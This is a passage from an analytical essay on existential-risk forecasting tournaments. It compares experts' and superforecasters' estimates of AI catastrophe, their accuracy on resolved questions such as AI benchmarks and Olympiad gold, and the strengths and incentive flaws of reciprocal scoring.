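The survey also shows why sorting experts into two camps is risky. In it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is coherent, since a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention.

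The sceptics in the 2023 project are stronger evidence against the ignorance explanation. Their estimate had barely changed after a median of 80 hours' work, and the institute judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position omitted that group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

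### Different starting points, or stubbornness?

The two groups in the 2023 project started from different views of the world. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which is consistent with a disagreement about how fragile the world is.

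People with different starting points can disagree for a long time without making a mistake. Under Bayes' theorem, people who agree on the strength of a piece of evidence multiply their odds by the same factor. Suppose two people agree that something they observe is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should move to 71%, and someone who started at 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 832) should move to 1.2%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

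In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the lack of persuasion in the 2022 tournament would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence like good Bayesians. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

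That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it overtakes people should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how far others agree is harder to excuse, because it shows a lack of interest in what they believe, or at least a failure to find out. The sceptics showed signs of closed-mindedness too. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong.

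In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This might reflect conformity or sensible deference to people who follow the evidence closely.

I think different starting points best explain the 2023 result, because the participants had enough time to understand each other. In the 2022 tournament, hurried and badly organised discussion may have mattered just as much. If the disagreement does come from different starting points, averaging the two sides' numbers doesn't correct anyone's error. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%, but neither side has given a reason to believe either figure.

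### Who was right about the first 38 questions?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could be due to chance.

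Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For the same reason, they would be useless for forecasting human extinction, since a prediction of no change would be right every year until the year extinction happened.

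The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The improvement over a typical individual required only calculating the median. Persuading everyone to adopt the median would have made the typical person more accurate but, as the relation between error and spread implies, would not have improved the median itself.

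### What agreement would have done to the AI forecasts

The largest errors about AI concerned three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and MMLU (the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, and the midpoint between the two. The last row gives the average squared error, with each result treated as a yes-or-no event (lower is better).

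| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Average squared error | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Deferring to the superforecasters would have raised the experts' squared error on these questions by about 40%, although it would have been a reasonable request in 2022 because the superforecasters had better forecasting records. Having the superforecasters defer to the experts would have produced better forecasts, but still poor ones. For comparison, answering 50% to all four questions would have given a squared error of 0.25. No coherence check would have detected these errors.

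Panels should not always follow the experts, because the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

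In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. The AI experts may have known more about AI, or people may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on. Four AI results are too few to tell which, especially since most of them probably share one cause, faster progress in language models.

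The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows a similar pattern. Its experts and superforecasters mostly agree, but where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. The public usually expects less progress than the experts. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Many of the panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040, so nobody can score those forecasts yet.

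When two groups are wrong in the same direction, a compromise between them can't correct the error. Any compromise on Olympiad gold would have fallen between 2.3% and 8.6%. Correcting a shared error takes new evidence or forecasters with different expectations. The leaders of AI companies, for example, predict much faster progress than the panel's median expert, so including them would raise the average. But they have a financial interest in high expectations.

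### Does a good short-range record show who is right about extinction?

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were therefore not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range questions, because people who disagreed about extinction had given surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. The outcomes could therefore barely show which group was more accurate. Suppose the worried participants give a benchmark result a 24% chance and the others give it 20%. If it happens, someone who found both groups equally credible should favour the worried group by only 1.2 to 1.

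The difference between experts and superforecasters on AI was much larger. On the Olympiad question alone, the result favours the experts' forecast by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost 4 to 1. That is a reason to give the experts' views on AI progress more weight than in 2022. It is only indirect evidence about extinction, because someone can predict AI's capabilities correctly and still be wrong about its effects.

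When superforecasters in the tournament had to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to over 1.5%. The experts' estimate was 3%. If superforecasters are underestimating AI progress, correcting that mistake could close a good part of the gap. But in the 2023 project, the two sides agreed that powerful AI was very likely by 2100, and their estimates of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100.

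More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Paying people to predict each other

Researchers who can't wait for the outcome can score forecasters on consistency, with the weaknesses already described, or on how well they predict the answers of other good forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that have no contact and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

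But there are other ways to win. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating pandemic deaths over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all guess zero, all copy 100 million from a quick internet search, or all research carefully and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the first two outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person is known to work hard and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

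The second assumption fails for AI catastrophe because careful forecasters can still disagree widely. After weeks of careful work, the two groups in the 2023 project were at 20% and 0.12%. A forecaster who has to predict another team's estimate therefore needs to know who is on that team.

The paper also has a mathematical model, in which forecasters care about being right and about being close to the others. If α is the weight a person gives to the truth and π is the weight the prize adds to matching, the best answer is

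forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

In the model, each person's only information is an independent, unbiased piece of evidence. Their best guess about the others' average is their own estimate, so they report it honestly. Suppose instead that someone believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to average 2%. If the prize counts matching the others three times as much as matching the truth, that person's best answer is (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4 = 4%, which hides most of their disagreement.

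The paper's main protection against this is choosing forecasters with strong records, because people should then have less reason to expect the others to be biased. The Olympiad question shows that this protection is limited. Someone who in 2022 gave AI a 50% chance of gold would have had a Brier score of 0.25, far better than the 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. If forecasts had instead been scored by their squared distance from the superforecasters' median, the 50% forecast would have scored 0.23 and a copied 2.3% would have scored a perfect zero.

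Private information raises a similar problem, since forecasters do better by ignoring a fact that the other team won't know. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This argument works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for an unpublished test result at an AI company, because everyone outside the company will miss it together.

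### How well has reciprocal scoring worked?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions, including ones about oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives the median error relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers are better.

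| Reward | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome on the first measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Both were clearly better than no incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the superforecasters' answers were tied to the truth because they were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within weeks. In a tournament about 2100, each side would be predicting people whose answers nobody will check for decades.

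In a second study, from August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers, but both teams could read the same published models. Despite the teams' agreement, the forecasts of total deaths were too low. The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

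Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed the researchers' anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. That distortion is modest, but it might be larger on AI risk, where forecasters know that others disagree with them by a factor of ten or more.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued for using reciprocal scoring on existential risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The 2022 tournament kept people's own estimates separate from their predictions of others' estimates, which was wise because it left them free to disagree. Participants who better predicted others' estimates gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk.

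That result may not be evidence that the risks are low, because people often assume that others think as they do, and then those closest to the middle score best. If three people believe the risk is 0.4%, 3% and 30%, and each expects the group's median to match their own view, the person at 3% will predict it perfectly, whether the true risk is 0.01% or 50%.

### A vote share reported as a probability

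Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked respondents to predict what share of votes slow, moderate and rapid progress would each receive, and the institute at first reported those predicted shares as probabilities.

Readers found a second mistake in the same report. "Closest to rapid progress" is a weaker claim than "rapid progress", because the closest of three descriptions can still be inaccurate.

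The institute has corrected the wording, but the confusion between vote shares and probabilities still matters for anyone who checks or adjusts estimates for coherence. The expected shares for the three scenarios add up to 100%, as probabilities would, so a researcher could use them in the law of total probability without noticing the error.
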